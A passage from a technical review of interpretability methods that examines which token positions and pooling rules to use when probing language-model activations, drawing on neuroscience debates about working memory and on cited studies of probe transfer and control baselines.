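Most follow-up studies have tested other models but still averaged over tokens. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (Van der Ben, Baur and colleagues, 2026) built emotion vectors for Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B. As in Sonnet 4.5, the main axis of variation among the vectors correlated with human ratings of how pleasant each emotion is, with peak values of 0.76 and 0.83. The study always averaged over each story's tokens, so it can't show whether reading at a different position would change the results. *Reading Between The Lines* (2026) also averaged from the 50th token on, but for a different reason, to reduce the influence of prompt-format tokens.

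*Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) compares the midpoint of a story the model is writing with the last token of a passage it is reading. The task changes along with the token position, so the comparison cannot separate their effects.

Hollowell provides the most relevant case, partly by accident. Sofroniew and colleagues used 12 messages that imply an emotion without naming it, such as one about a dog that died that morning, and took readings at the colon after "Assistant". Hollowell took readings at the last token of the user's message instead, and the implied emotion did not score highest for any of the 12 messages. Hollowell writes that the choice of position "guaranteed" a weaker match, citing correlations of 0.59 and 0.87 from the original study.

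Position was not the only problem, because some vectors gave high readings on every message. After Hollowell subtracted each vector's average reading, the right emotion was among the top 15 of 171 in all 12 cases. Hollowell treats this as a clue rather than a finding because the correction came after the planned test had failed. Gemma 2 27B is also a base model, which means it wasn't trained as a chat assistant. It could still process a conversation with speaker labels, so researchers could repeat the test at the colon. Hollowell notes that the original study's token-level findings have not been replicated in Gemma.

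### Sustained firing, bursts and silent storage

Neuroscientists have a similar dispute about working memory, the ability to keep something in mind for a few seconds. Funahashi, Bruce and Goldman-Rakic (1989), in *Mnemonic coding of visual space in the monkey's dorsolateral prefrontal cortex*, trained monkeys to remember where a light had flashed and to look there after a delay. Many prefrontal neurons kept firing during the delay, at rates that depended on the remembered location. For a long time, the standard view was that this sustained firing is the memory.

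Lundqvist, Rose and colleagues (2016) challenged that view in *Gamma and Beta Bursts Underlie Working Memory*. On single trials, they found brief bursts of activity at varying times, which look like steady activity when averaged over trials. Constantinidis, Funahashi and colleagues (2018) defended the older view in *Persistent Spiking Activity Underlies Working Memory*. They pointed to neurons that fire throughout the delay on single trials, and argued that a population can sustain a memory even if individual neurons fire irregularly.

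A third possibility is that the memory survives for a while without any firing. *Synaptic Theory of Working Memory* (Mongillo, Barak and Tsodyks, 2008) models a process in which calcium left over from recent firing strengthens a neuron's outgoing connections. The strengthening decays roughly as e^(−t/1.5), with t in seconds, so about half is left after one second and 14% after three. During that time, a burst of input to the whole network can bring the memory back, even if the input contains no information about what to remember.

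Such storage would be "activity-silent", and researchers look for it by stimulating the brain and examining the response. In *Dynamic hidden states underlying working-memory-guided behavior*, Wolff, Jochim and colleagues (2017) asked people to remember the orientation of striped patterns. During the delay they flashed the same bright shape on every trial. The EEG response to the flash revealed the remembered orientation, but not the orientation of a pattern participants knew they no longer needed. Since the flash never changed, differences in the response must have come from the state of the brain.

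A memory that becomes readable after a flash was not necessarily silent before it. In *Restoration of fMRI decodability does not imply latent working memory states*, Schneegans and Bays (2017) showed that weak but sustained activity could produce the same pattern by falling below what a decoder can detect and then rising again. In *Pinging the brain with visual impulses reveals electrically active, not activity-silent, working memories*, Barbosa, Lozano-Soldevilla and Compte (2021) reanalysed the flash experiments and argued that ongoing electrical activity had carried the memories throughout. Whether a memory appears silent therefore depends on how sensitive the measurement is.

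The three accounts correspond roughly to three patterns of readings in a language model:

| Working memory | Language model | Expected readings |
|---|---|---|
| Sustained firing | Every new token carries the state | High even in neutral passages |
| Brief bursts | The model fetches the state where it matters | High when the text mentions the person again, low in between |
| Activity-silent storage | Only earlier tokens hold the state | Low until something calls for it |

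In a transformer, the second and third rows describe the same mechanism, in which attention retrieves information stored at earlier tokens. *Learning to Remember* (2026) calls the key-value cache "a form of working memory by default". *Artificial Intelligence Software Structured to Simulate Human Working Memory* (2022) argues that the cache is closer to an external record, from which the model can repeatedly compute what it needs without keeping a small set of items active.

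Studies of attention fit the idea that models fetch emotional information from earlier tokens when they need it. *From Encoding to Generation* (2026) reports that Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct gave emotional words in the user's message 1.89 times as much attention per token as the other words while writing its replies. In *Emotion is not External Knowledge*, Tang, Wan and colleagues (2026) used activation patching to find a sparse set of attention heads that route emotional cues, including cues that remain relevant after a change of topic. The patching is stronger evidence, because high attention to a word does not establish what the model takes from it.

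The analogy breaks down because neuroscientists disagree about whether silent storage holds memories at all, whereas a language model is known to have a cache that keeps earlier vectors without decay for as long as they stay in it. It is unclear whether those vectors already contain the character's emotion or only the information needed to work it out.

### Does a question reveal a state or create it?

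Adding a question to a text seems equivalent to flashing a shape. A researcher might end a story with "How does Maria feel?" and read the activations at the question mark. If Maria's sadness is readable there but not just before the question, the model may have retrieved a state it had already computed, or it may have computed the state because of the question.

The question cannot change the vectors at earlier tokens, as *On the Multi-Index, Multi-Rate, and Multi-Phase Dynamics of Decoder-Only Language Models* (2026) states formally. All the new computation therefore happens at the question's tokens, using the question and the cached story. This differs from a brain, where a flash might reactivate the cells that held the memory.

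The question "How does Maria feel?" also differs from the flash in that it specifies what to work out. The flash was the same whatever people were remembering and gave them no task. Because the cache contains a detailed record of the story, a capable model could infer Maria's mood for the first time at the question mark. A correct reading there shows that the model can answer the question, but not that it had been keeping track of Maria's mood before then.

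The Assistant colon is a middle case because the words between the user's full stop and the colon were the same in all eight prompts, like a flash, but also prompted a reply. The correlation of 0.87 could reflect a tone the model computed at the colon, so it does not imply that the tone was already present but unread at the full stop.

Similar doubts arise when researchers ask a model to identify an emotion before recording its activations. Choi and Weber told their models to classify the emotion of each text and then averaged the activations over the whole sequence. Their results show how the models represent emotions when given that task, and may not hold for a model that is reading without it.

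A model's answers about its state are also hard to interpret because the model can read its own earlier words. In *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026), researchers added a topic vector to a model's activations while it wrote, then had it choose between that topic and an alternative. Llama chose the injected topic in 88 to 97% of trials at the two higher doses. It did equally well when it saw only the text written with the vector active, because that text was about the injected topic, such as the ocean or bread. Without the text-only comparison, the answers would have looked like reports of an internal state.

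Language models allow better controls than brain experiments do. A researcher can cache a story and then continue it with a question about Maria's feelings, a question about the weather in the story, or a neutral phrase such as "The next morning", so that all three branches share the same earlier vectors. If a probe can read Maria's sadness in all three branches, the model carries it forward. If the probe can read it only after the question about her feelings, the model more likely retrieves or computes it on demand, provided the probe works equally well on all three kinds of text.

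To test whether the model retrieves Maria's emotion or computes it when asked, the researcher could mix two caches. They would come from versions of the story that match token for token, except for a few words that make Maria sad in one and happy in the other. The question's tokens would attend to the sad version's cache in the lower layers and the happy version's cache in the upper layers. If the model answers "happy", it is probably using an emotion it computed while processing the story. If it answers "sad", it is more likely to be computing the emotion from the wording after the question is asked. This mixture never occurs in normal use and might disrupt the model's processing, so the experiment would also need a control that mixes caches from two differently worded stories in which Maria is sad.

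## Combining readings from many tokens

A researcher who doesn't know which token position to read can read all of them and combine the results, which is called pooling. Pooling combines many positions within one text, unlike time-locked averaging, which combines the same position across many texts. Pooling lowers the risk of missing a state by looking at the wrong token, but every pooling rule misses some patterns, and most ignore token order.

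### Five rules and their blind spots

Suppose a linear probe gives the token at position t the score s(t) = w·h(t) + b, with positive scores indicating the state. For a passage of T tokens, the common rules are:

- Last token: s(T)
- Mean: (1/T) Σ s(t)
- Maximum: the largest s(t)
- Softmax weighting: Σ a(t) s(t), where a(t) = exp(s(t)/τ) / Σ exp(s(u)/τ)
- Maximum of a rolling mean: the largest value of (1/k)[s(t−k+1) + … + s(t)]

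The softmax weights a(t) add up to 1 and are larger for tokens with higher scores. With a small τ the rule behaves like the maximum, and with a large τ like the mean. Attention pooling is a variant that replaces s(t)/τ in the weights with q·h(t), where q is a second vector that the probe learns during training, so a token's weight no longer depends on its score.

The table shows the rules' results on passages of 1,000 tokens. In the first three passages, a few tokens score +8, none of them near the end, and the rest score −1. The softmax rule uses τ = 1, the rolling mean covers ten tokens, and the scattered tokens are 100 apart.

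| Rule | Ten adjacent tokens at +8 | Ten scattered tokens at +8 | One token at +8 | Every token at −0.91 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last token | −1 | −1 | −1 | −0.91 |
| Mean | −0.91 | −0.91 | −0.99 | −0.91 |
| Maximum | +8 | +8 | +8 | −0.91 |
| Softmax weighting | +7.89 | +7.89 | +7.01 | −0.91 |
| Maximum of rolling mean | +8 | −0.10 | −0.10 | −0.91 |

The mean dilutes a short signal. With 10 tokens at +8 and 990 at −1, the mean is −0.91, and 112 of the 1,000 tokens would have to be at +8 to raise it above zero. The mean also cannot distinguish a strong signal in a few places from a weak one everywhere, as the first and last columns show.

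The maximum detects short signals but cannot distinguish one high-scoring token from many. Softmax and attention weighting have a similar problem because their weights always sum to 1, no matter how many tokens should get a high weight. The rolling mean detects sustained runs but misses signals that are scattered or last only a token or two. The last-token rule works only if the model has carried the state forward to the final token.

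The maximum has a further weakness, which grows with the length of the text. Suppose the probe wrongly produces a high score at one token in 10,000, independently of the other tokens. The chance that a harmless text contains at least one false spike is

1 − 0.9999ᵀ

A maximum rule would therefore flag about 3% of harmless texts of 300 tokens and 26% of those of 3,000 tokens. To flag only 1% of the longer texts, the probe would have to make such an error less than once in about 300,000 tokens. If false spikes cluster, for instance on a phrase repeated within one text, they affect fewer texts. The mean averages out independent errors in a long text, but it also averages out a signal that lasts only ten tokens, so it is more likely to miss such a signal as texts get longer. The rolling mean is a compromise. It reduces a lone false spike of +8 to −0.10, but does the same to a real signal that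 lasts one token.

### Averaging activations or averaging scores

A researcher can average the activations and score the result, or score every token and average the scores. For a fixed linear probe the two are identical:

w·[(1/T) Σ h(t)] + b = (1/T) Σ [w·h(t) + b]

Applying a nonlinear function to each token's score before averaging can give a different result from applying it to the average score. If half the tokens score +6 and half score −4, the mean score is +1, which the logistic function converts to a probability of 0.73. Converting each score first and then averaging the probabilities gives 0.51.

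Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, use a different nonlinear step. They describe each activation by its angles to a fixed set of example activations, so that a probe can work on several models. To monitor a model's replies for unsafe content, they compute the angles at every token and then average them. Averaging the activations first could give different angles. Suppose one token's activation points the same way as an example activation, and another token's activation is ten times as long and at right angles to the example. The average of the two angles is 45 degrees, but the angle of the averaged activation is 84 degrees.

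The order also matters for training. Averaging activations before training cancels out much of the variation between words, whereas training on single tokens, each labelled with the class of the whole passage, includes many tokens that carry little sign of that class. The two methods will usually produce different weights w.

"Max pooling" refers to two different operations. One takes the highest token score. The other takes the largest value across tokens separately for each of the activation vector's several thousand dimensions, which produces a vector that may not resemble the activations at any token.

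### When the last token is a good summary

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared the last token with two kinds of pooling in three models. The probes classified answers to questions as true or false, and Yelp reviews as positive or negative. Last-token probes reached AUROCs of 0.957 to 0.969 for truthfulness and 0.968 to 0.983 for sentiment. Taking the maximum score over tokens instead lowered the AUROC in all six model-task pairs, by 0.043 to 0.101.

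Mean pooling lowered the AUROC for truthfulness by 0.007 to 0.016, and the loss was significant in two of the three models. It raised the AUROC for sentiment by 0.006 to 0.015, but none of the gains was significant after correction for multiple tests. Sadeghi and Becker suggest that averaging does no harm for sentiment because a review expresses sentiment throughout.

The poor result for the maximum is weak evidence about how well that rule works in general, because Sadeghi and Becker trained the probe on last tokens and then applied it unchanged to every other token, where a different direction may separate the classes. For mean pooling, they retrained the probe on the averages. They acknowledge that they did not test a probe trained on all token positions.

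The last token is a much worse choice when the model keeps writing after it has answered. In a study of hallucination detection, Wang and colleagues let models write up to 30 tokens in reply to short questions. Mistral-7B usually stopped after one sentence, but Llama-3.1-8B often continued to the limit, contradicting its answer, going off topic or repeating itself. When asked which corner of Missouri a radio station was in, it answered with the Ozark Mountains and then kept restating that.

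For Llama, reading the last token of the first sentence instead of the last token of the reply raised the average AUROC over five datasets from 0.725 to 0.875. For Mistral, whose replies had little trailing text to remove, it rose only from 0.853 to 0.869. Cutting the replies after the first sentence also helped methods that don't use activations, so the trailing text obscured the answer for every method. For Llama, a baseline that only compares wording improved from 0.620 to 0.819.

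Wang and colleagues chose the first sentence as an easier-to-find substitute for the tokens that state the exact answer, such as a name or a date. They describe earlier work by Orgad and colleagues, *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2025), which compared these exact-answer tokens with the last token of the prompt and the last token of the reply, and found that probes worked best at the exact-answer tokens. Finding those tokens requires a reference answer and often a second language model. That is acceptable in an experiment, but a new question in ordinary use has no reference answer.

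### When pooling helps

Wang, Isola and Cheung (2026) found a much larger advantage for averaging in *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)*. They gave Qwen3-14B 1,024 image captions, asked it to imagine each scene, and recorded its final-layer activations over the first 128 tokens it wrote. They calculated how similar the captions were to one another in these activations, and how similar the corresponding images were to one another in a vision model. Their score is 1 when the two sets of similarities agree perfectly and about 0 when they are unrelated.

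The mean over all 128 tokens scored 0.411, compared with 0.351 for the element-wise maximum, 0.293 for attention weighting, and 0.291 for the best single position, even though that position was chosen after the results were known. The last token was particularly disadvantaged because the 128-token cut-off often fell mid-sentence.

The mean over prompt tokens scored only 0.184, no better than the best single tokens near the prompt's end. Early prompt tokens cannot reflect the caption text that comes after them, so including them dilutes the average.

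Wang, Isola and Cheung conclude that different generated tokens hold complementary parts of the meaning. Averaging over tokens gave no benefit when they paired the captions with the wrong images, so the gain with the correct images is not an artefact of the measure. But the gain could also arise if every token held the same meaning plus noise related to the word being written, because averaging T tokens divides the variance of independent noise by T and leaves the shared part intact. Their best evidence for complementary information is that combining activations from three captions, each describing a different part of one photograph, worked better than using any one of them. However, those captions were separate replies, not different tokens of the same reply.

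### The best rule depends on the question

In *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations*, Hazenoot, Ren and Zohrehvand (2026) trained separate probes for last-token, mean and element-wise maximum pooling in four models. The probes detected whether sentences from company reports and news articles concerned environmental, social or governance matters, with 2,000 labelled sentences for each topic. The best environmental probe used the last token and was 95.1% accurate, but this was effectively a tie with maximum pooling in the same model, which was 0.1 points lower. For social content, maximum pooling was the most accurate method in all four models, 0.7 to 1.9 points ahead of the last token.

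The last-token readings also depended more on the prompt than the mean-pooled readings did. Hazenoot and colleagues placed each sentence inside a prompt that usually ended with a question about its topic, so the last token came after the question. Across seven versions of the governance prompt, the accuracy of last-token probes varied by 3.2 to 4.8 points, depending on the model, while the accuracy of mean-pooled probes varied by 0.6 to 2.4 points.

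Mean pooling was never the most accurate rule for the social sentences, but it was the best at measuring how much of a text concerned a topic. Hazenoot and colleagues built paragraphs of ten sentences, with anywhere from zero to ten on topic. The mean-pooled score had a rank correlation of 0.82 to 0.93 with the number of on-topic sentences, compared with 0.61 to 0.89 for whichever rule had done best on single sentences in each case. The arithmetic predicts this result, because off-topic tokens dilute the mean, which makes a topic harder to detect but lets the score track how much of the text concerns it. The paragraphs were random collections of sentences, so the result may not carry over exactly to real prose.

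An attention probe learns how much weight to give each token, instead of following a fixed rule such as taking the mean or the last token. EleutherAI tested attention probes on two small Gemma models. The probes could learn several sets of weights (heads) and could also learn to favour early or late tokens. On one collection of datasets, which included news topics and product reviews, mean pooling usually beat the last token, and attention probes with eight heads mostly beat both of EleutherAI's mean-pooling variants. On a second collection, the last token usually beat the mean, and attention probes had no clear advantage over the last token. An attention probe can reproduce the last-token rule exactly by giving the final position all the weight, so more flexible probes evidently do not always learn the best rule from the available data.

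Pooling can also affect how far a probe's probabilities can be trusted. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, trained probes to predict whether a model's forecasts of world events would prove correct. Attention probes separated right from wrong forecasts well but were overconfident. Covariance probes separated them about as well and gave more accurate probabilities. These probes average products of learned features:

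C(i, j) = (1/T) Σ (Lᵢ·h(t)) (Rⱼ·h(t))

Averaging the product of two features across tokens can show whether they occur at the same tokens. If each feature equals 1 at half the tokens and 0 elsewhere, its mean is 0.5 whether the two coincide or alternate, but the average product is 0.5 if they coincide and 0 if they alternate.

Sarfati and colleagues used a covariance probe for their main forecasting model. For competition mathematics, however, a last-token probe, read just before the model stated its final answer, did better on their validation data. It reached an AUROC of 0.894 on new problems. A single token may have been enough because the model had finished its working by that point.

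### What a pooled score implies about timing

A pooled score can provide evidence that a model represents a state somewhere in a passage, but not at which tokens, because the mean, the maximum and softmax weighting do not change when the token scores are shuffled. In Wang, Isola and Cheung's data, agreement with the images changed from token to token as the model moved from a generic opening to repeating the prompt, recalling facts and describing the scene. Inserting "Let me recall what I know" at the start of a reply sharply increased agreement before the model had written anything about the scene. Shuffling the activations removed these phases from the curve but necessarily left the mean over all 128 tokens unchanged.

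A claim that the state is represented somewhere among the tokens also needs a control, because a linear probe on averaged activations can add up evidence from separate words, such as "gripping" and "dull" in a film review, even if no single vector represents the reviewer's overall verdict. Repeating the analysis on input embeddings, as Liu did for the room stories, shows how much of the probe's score this adding up can explain.

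Running averages seem to restore the timing, but they lag behind the state. In one experiment, Bakker and Louizos predict whether a model will solve a maths problem from the average of all activations so far, at 64, 128 or 256 tokens. Suppose a state is absent for the first 100 tokens and fully present afterwards. The running mean at token n is then (n − 100)/n, which is only 0.22 at token 128 and does not reach 0.5 until token 200. If m(a) and m(b) are the running means at tokens a and b, the mean over only the tokens in between is

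[b·m(b) − a·m(a)] / (b − a)

With a = 100 and b = 128, this gives 1, the correct value. The same subtraction works on averaged activations, but a probe trained on long averages may be less accurate on short ones.

The maximum points to a particular token, but a score can cross the threshold at token 40 and peak at token 400. Attention weights can also suggest where to look. In biographies, for example, one of EleutherAI's probes gave high weight to words that indicate gender. But the weights must add up to 1, so a token can lose weight because a later one gets more, even if the state is equally readable at both.

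## Moving a probe from one position to another

A model may represent the same state in different forms at two positions. A researcher can test for this by training a probe at one position and applying it unchanged at the other. *Characterizing the dynamics of mental representations* (King and Dehaene, 2014) describes a systematic version of this test, called temporal generalization, for brain recordings.

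### Training at one position and testing at every other

The researcher trains a separate classifier at each time t and tests it on held-out recordings from every time t′. The scores form a matrix with a row for each training time and a column for each test time. The diagonal, where t = t′, contains the scores from ordinary probing.

The same procedure works for tokens. Suppose half of a set of messages open with sad news and half with good news, and all of them continue with "My train leaves at noon." A researcher trains probes for the user's mood at four positions. At each one, the two groups of activations lie two standard deviations apart along some direction, with equal noise in every direction. If θ is the angle between the directions at t and t′, the moved probe has

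AUROC = Φ(√2 · cos θ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This gives 0.92 when the directions coincide and 0.5 when they are at right angles. In the table, cos θ is 0.9 within each pair of neighbouring positions and 0.1 between the pairs.

| Trained at | Full stop after the news | "noon" | End-of-turn marker | Assistant colon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full stop after the news | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
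| "noon" | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| End-of-turn marker | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Assistant colon | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.90 | 0.92 |

This block pattern suggests that the model represents the mood in one form during the message and in another as the reply approaches. If all sixteen scores were about 0.92, the pattern would be a square, suggesting one form throughout. If only the diagonal scores were high, each position would have its own form. An ordinary plot of score by position would be a flat line at 0.92 in all three cases.

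Brain recordings show both of the simpler patterns. King and Dehaene describe an experiment in which people heard four identical sounds and then either the same sound or a different one. Classifiers could detect the different sound from about 100 to 400 milliseconds after it began, but each classifier worked only briefly, giving a diagonal. A later response, to rare melodies, gave a square. *Hierarchical dynamic coding coordinates speech comprehension in the human brain* suggests that a changing code would keep successive speech sounds and words from overlapping, since each remains readable from brain activity for longer than it lasts.

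A language model could produce a square even if it retrieves the state on demand, because attention could write the state in the same direction every time. A diagonal also does not show that the model loses the state between positions.

In *Under the Hood* (2018), Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues used the method on an LSTM, an older type of language model that carries information forward in a fixed-size memory because it cannot look back at earlier words. They probed for whether a sentence's verb should be singular or plural. The subject was at position 0 and the verb at position 6, with a noun of the opposite grammatical number at position 3. A classifier trained on all positions together did poorly at positions between the subject and the verb, although the network was good at choosing the right verb form.

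Training a separate classifier for each position helped explain this. Classifiers trained on positions 1 to 5 worked about equally well on one another's activations, while those trained on the subject and the verb transferred poorly. Giulianelli and colleagues concluded that the network uses a short-term code around the subject and a longer-lasting one afterwards. In an LSTM, information about the subject can reach the verb only through the states in between, so the transfer among positions 1 to 5 is much better evidence of persistence than it would be in a transformer.

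When the network chose the wrong verb form, the classifier's accuracy at positions 4 and 5 fell below chance. A classifier that is wrong more often than chance is detecting something related to the label, and here it may have been the number of the intervening noun. Giulianelli and colleagues instead interpret the drop as a loss of information.

### Why a probe can fail where the state is readable

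A simple model separates the possible causes. Let y be +1 when the state is present and −1 when it is absent, and let the activation at position t be

h(t) = m(t) + y · a(t) · u(t) + noise

where m(t) is the midpoint between the two classes, u(t) is the direction that separates them and a(t) is the strength of the signal. A linear probe from another position, with weights w and offset b, gives the score

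[w · m(t) + b] + y · a(t) · [w · u(t)] + noise

**A shifted average** changes the first bracket. Suppose the two classes typically score +2 and −2 where the probe was trained, and the average score is 5 higher at the new position. The classes then score +7 and +3, so the probe labels nearly everything positive and its accuracy drops to about 50%. The AUROC stays the same because the order of the scores has not changed, which is why King and Dehaene recommend it over accuracy. A similar shift can affect probes on texts longer than those in their training data.

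Centring, which subtracts the average activation at each position, removes the shift and requires no labels. *Deep Latents, Long Memory* (Cagnetta and Acevedo, 2026) shows that this works exactly at the input of a transformer that adds a position vector to each token's embedding, because the subtraction cancels the position vector. But centring can do harm when the classes are unbalanced. If 90% of cases at a position are positive, and positive cases score +2 and negative cases −2, the average is 1.6. Centring moves the positive cases to +0.4, close to the decision boundary, and noise will push many of them over it.

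**A change of scale** is usually less serious. If the activations at a position shrink by half around their average, centred scores of ±2 become ±1. Accuracy and AUROC are unaffected, but the probe's probability for a typical positive case drops from 0.88 to 0.73. If the signal shrinks but the noise does not, AUROC also falls, and retraining cannot fully restore it. A difference in signal strength can also make probes transfer better in one direction than the other. In simulations by King and Dehaene, classifiers trained on strong signals worked better on weak ones than the reverse. *All spectral frequencies of neural activity reveal semantic representation* therefore infers a changed code only when each of two classifiers works at the time it was trained on and fails at the other's.

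**A rotated direction** reduces w · u(t). This happens, for example, when a probe for the present speaker's emotion is applied to the other speaker's emotion, which has a separate vector. Centring does not help, but retraining the probe at the new position does. Moderate rotation has a surprisingly small effect. In the mood example, turning the direction by 45 degrees lowers the AUROC only from 0.92 to 0.84. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) explains that a probe is sensitive only to movement along its own weights. The study moves probes between models rather than positions, and uses a probe trained on the new model as the ceiling. A probe trained at the new position is a similarly useful ceiling when moving between positions.

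For a linear probe and balanced classes, the results distinguish the cases as follows:

| What differs at the new position | AUROC of the moved probe | Its accuracy after centring | Retrained probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average or overall scale | Unchanged | Recovers | Works |
| Direction, by about 90 degrees | About 0.5 | About 50% | Works |
| Direction, reversed | Below 0.5 | Below 50% | Works |
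| State not linearly readable | About 0.5 | About 50% | Fails |

In *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, Bhandari and colleagues (2026) show that a moved probe can be misleading without a retrained one for comparison. They had three small chat models answer trivia questions, added "True" or "False" after each answer, and trained nonlinear probes at the added word to detect whether it correctly labeled the answer. They then applied these probes at the last token of the answer, with nothing added.

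In Gemma-2-2b, the moved probe had an AUROC of 0.70, not far below the 0.77 of a probe trained at the last token. In Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-3B, the moved probes did not differ significantly from chance, but probes trained at the last token scored 0.75 and 0.62. The information was therefore available at the last token in all three models.

The result does not establish that the direction rotated. The moved probes had learned whether an added word matched the answer's correctness, and there was no such word at the last token. A shift in the average can also lower a nonlinear probe's AUROC.

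Other studies have found the same gap between moved and retrained probes. *Represented but misread* (2026) compared models before and after post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. At the last token of the prompt, probes trained on one version worked only partially on the other, but probes trained and tested on the same version still worked. The paper concludes that post-training "reorganized rather than replaced" the representation there. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* tested untrained networks and found that removing the sentence numbers from a text cut the accuracy of fixed probes from 20.6–28.9% to 11.1–12.2%. Removing the numbers also moved the remaining tokens, and the paper warns that such a failure does not show that the information is missing.

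### When transfer falls below chance

*A Bag of Concepts?* (2026) trained probes to identify roles in word pairs such as "doctor" and "nurse", then tested them on a new pair, "driver" and "passenger". Probes on the full residual stream did better than chance at the word itself, but at the end of the sentence they were right only 28% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing. A researcher who tested only the end of the sentence might conclude that the model has no general representation of roles.

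Below-chance transfer can also mean that the model's view of the facts has changed, rather than the way it represents them. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, trained a probe on Gemma 3 27B's activations at the word "Yes" or "No" after factual questions. To make it more robust, they included examples in which the user had declared an "opposite day" and the answers were reversed. They then inserted a conversation about the model's consciousness before new questions and measured

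margin = sum over questions of (score of the factual answer − score of the non-factual answer)

The margin remained positive for general science questions but became negative for questions related to the conversation, such as "Do you experience qualia?". A shifted average cannot explain this, because a shift common to both answers cancels in the subtraction. Reversing the probe's sign would correct the margin for the conversation-related questions but make it negative for the science questions. The most natural explanation is that the direction still tracks what the model treats as true in its current role, and that the conversation changed the role. Lampinen and colleagues favour a similar account. Retraining on the original labels would hide the change, since the new probe could learn the opposite sign for the conversation-related questions.

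### When the choice of position barely matters

Some features keep a similar direction over many tokens. Cagnetta and Acevedo measured this without labels by standardising the activations in a layer and computing their autocorrelation, the average dot product between positions a given distance apart. A feature raises the autocorrelation only if the model represents it in similar directions at both positions, so the measure would miss a feature that persists but keeps changing direction. In Gemma 2 9B, and in a small transformer trained on artificial sequences, the autocorrelation decayed more slowly with distance in deeper layers. Removing long-lasting features from the activations lowered the autocorrelation, while removing a short-lived one did not. A probe moved to another position may therefore do better in deep layers, at least for features like these.

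In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) report a case in which the exact token hardly mattered. They asked Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B to choose between pairs of tasks, converted the choices into a preference score for each task, and trained linear probes to predict the scores. They compared three positions between the user's message and the reply: the end-of-turn marker, the token that names the assistant's role, and the last newline before the reply.

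In Gemma, the best correlations between predicted and actual scores at these positions differed by less than 0.01. Averaging over the task's own tokens was visibly worse. Gilg and colleagues report that, from the middle layers upwards, probes from different positions pointed in essentially the same direction. However, the paper's similarity matrices compare layers within a position, so testing each position's probe at the other positions would be a useful check.

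The result is plausible because the tokens between the message and the reply are a fixed part of the chat format and add no information about the task. The result does not extend to positions inside the message. Neighbouring tokens can also affect the model's behaviour differently. Gilg and colleagues copied activations from a prompt that listed the same two tasks in the opposite order. Copying them at the end-of-turn marker and the newline after it reversed 57% of Gemma's choices. In a pilot, copying them at that newline alone had no effect.

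### Labels that a probe can guess from position

A probe can also succeed without detecting the state if the label changes predictably along the text. Suppose the label is the number of large files a web server has sent so far in a visitor's session. If each of 20 requests has a 30% chance of returning a large file, the average count after k requests is 0.3k. Position alone explains 58% of the variation in the count, so a probe that only detects position will look fairly accurate.

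In 2026, a researcher posted a small test of this kind on an online forum. The hypothesis was that a model represents a feature only if it needs the feature to predict the next token. Before downloading the web-server logs, the researcher publicly predicted that a probe for the running count would beat the same probe on an untrained model by no more than 0.10. The gap was 0.29, so the prediction failed. The gap was still 0.22 after the strictest control for position, so position might explain about a quarter of it.

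The test is weak evidence about language models in general. It comes from an informal post about toy transformers with at most 13 million parameters, and the researcher added the position controls after seeing the first result. The post also contains no evidence that the model uses the count. It does show why an untrained model is not a sufficient control. Training sharpened the model's representation of position, so a probe could beat the untrained baseline just by detecting position more accurately.

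The researcher used two controls that suit any label correlated with position. The first compares sessions only at their fifth request, which holds position constant. This is the cleaner control, but it reduces the data and supports a conclusion about that position only. The second regresses the count on position and trains the probe to predict the residuals. A linear regression leaves any curved relation in the residuals, so subtracting the average count at each position is safer.

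*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* adds a control that measures how easily a probe can detect position. The control gives all vectors from the same position the same random label, so a probe can learn the labels only by recognising each vector's position. A high score is a reason to compare the probe trained on the real labels with one trained on labels shuffled within each position.

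### Labels that a probe can guess from the token

Fixing the position does not remove clues in the token itself. In *Tiny Mech Interp Projects*, a quick experiment, Neel Nanda gave GPT-2 Small a fixed opening followed by seven random words, each one to three tokens long. A probe at the last token of each word predicted the word's place among the seven. Its predictions tended towards the right answer even among tokens at the same position, so it was not relying on position alone.

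Nanda points out another clue to a word's number. If the word's last token begins with a space, the word is a single token, which makes a higher number more likely at that position. For example, among words that end at the fourth token after the opening, the average number is 2.5 for single-token words and 2.1 for multi-token words. A probe could use this clue even if the model hasn't counted any words.

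Grammatical categories pose the same problem, because many words nearly always belong to one category. *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space* (2026) found that a probe trained on random labels reached 54% accuracy, compared with 88% for the real probe. Memorising words therefore accounts for much of a probe's accuracy, but not all of it.

*Beyond Decodability* (2026) predicts activations from the word and its grammatical category, the reverse of ordinary probing, then removes one of the two and measures how much the error grows. If removing the category doesn't increase the error, the category adds nothing beyond the word's identity, even if an ordinary probe can decode it well.

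Researchers can also train a second model on shuffled text. Shuffling tokens within each sequence preserves which tokens occur together but destroys their order, while shuffling them across the whole collection destroys both. The forum post used these controls on models trained on routes through London, Manhattan and Boston. A probe for the current area of the city scored 0.51 to 0.55 higher on the trained models than on an untrained model, but only 0.01 higher when the training data had been shuffled across the whole collection.

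That is weaker evidence than it looks that the models tracked location along the route. When the researcher swapped activations between routes to test their effect on the next step, most of the effect (0.74 out of 0.94) was already present in the token embeddings, before the first layer. The models had learned roughly where each street junction lies, and the current token named the junction. Comparing the probe's results with those from an untrained model and from one trained on fully shuffled text could not reveal this, because neither model had learned where the junctions lie.

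## Dating the moment a model settles on an answer

Reasoning models write out their reasoning before they answer. Researchers want to know whether this reasoning produces the answer or only justifies one the model already had. They often test this by training probes to predict the final answer at successive tokens of the reasoning. They treat the first position where the probes succeed as the moment the model settled on its answer, but that position depends heavily on what counts as success.

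### One rise, several onsets

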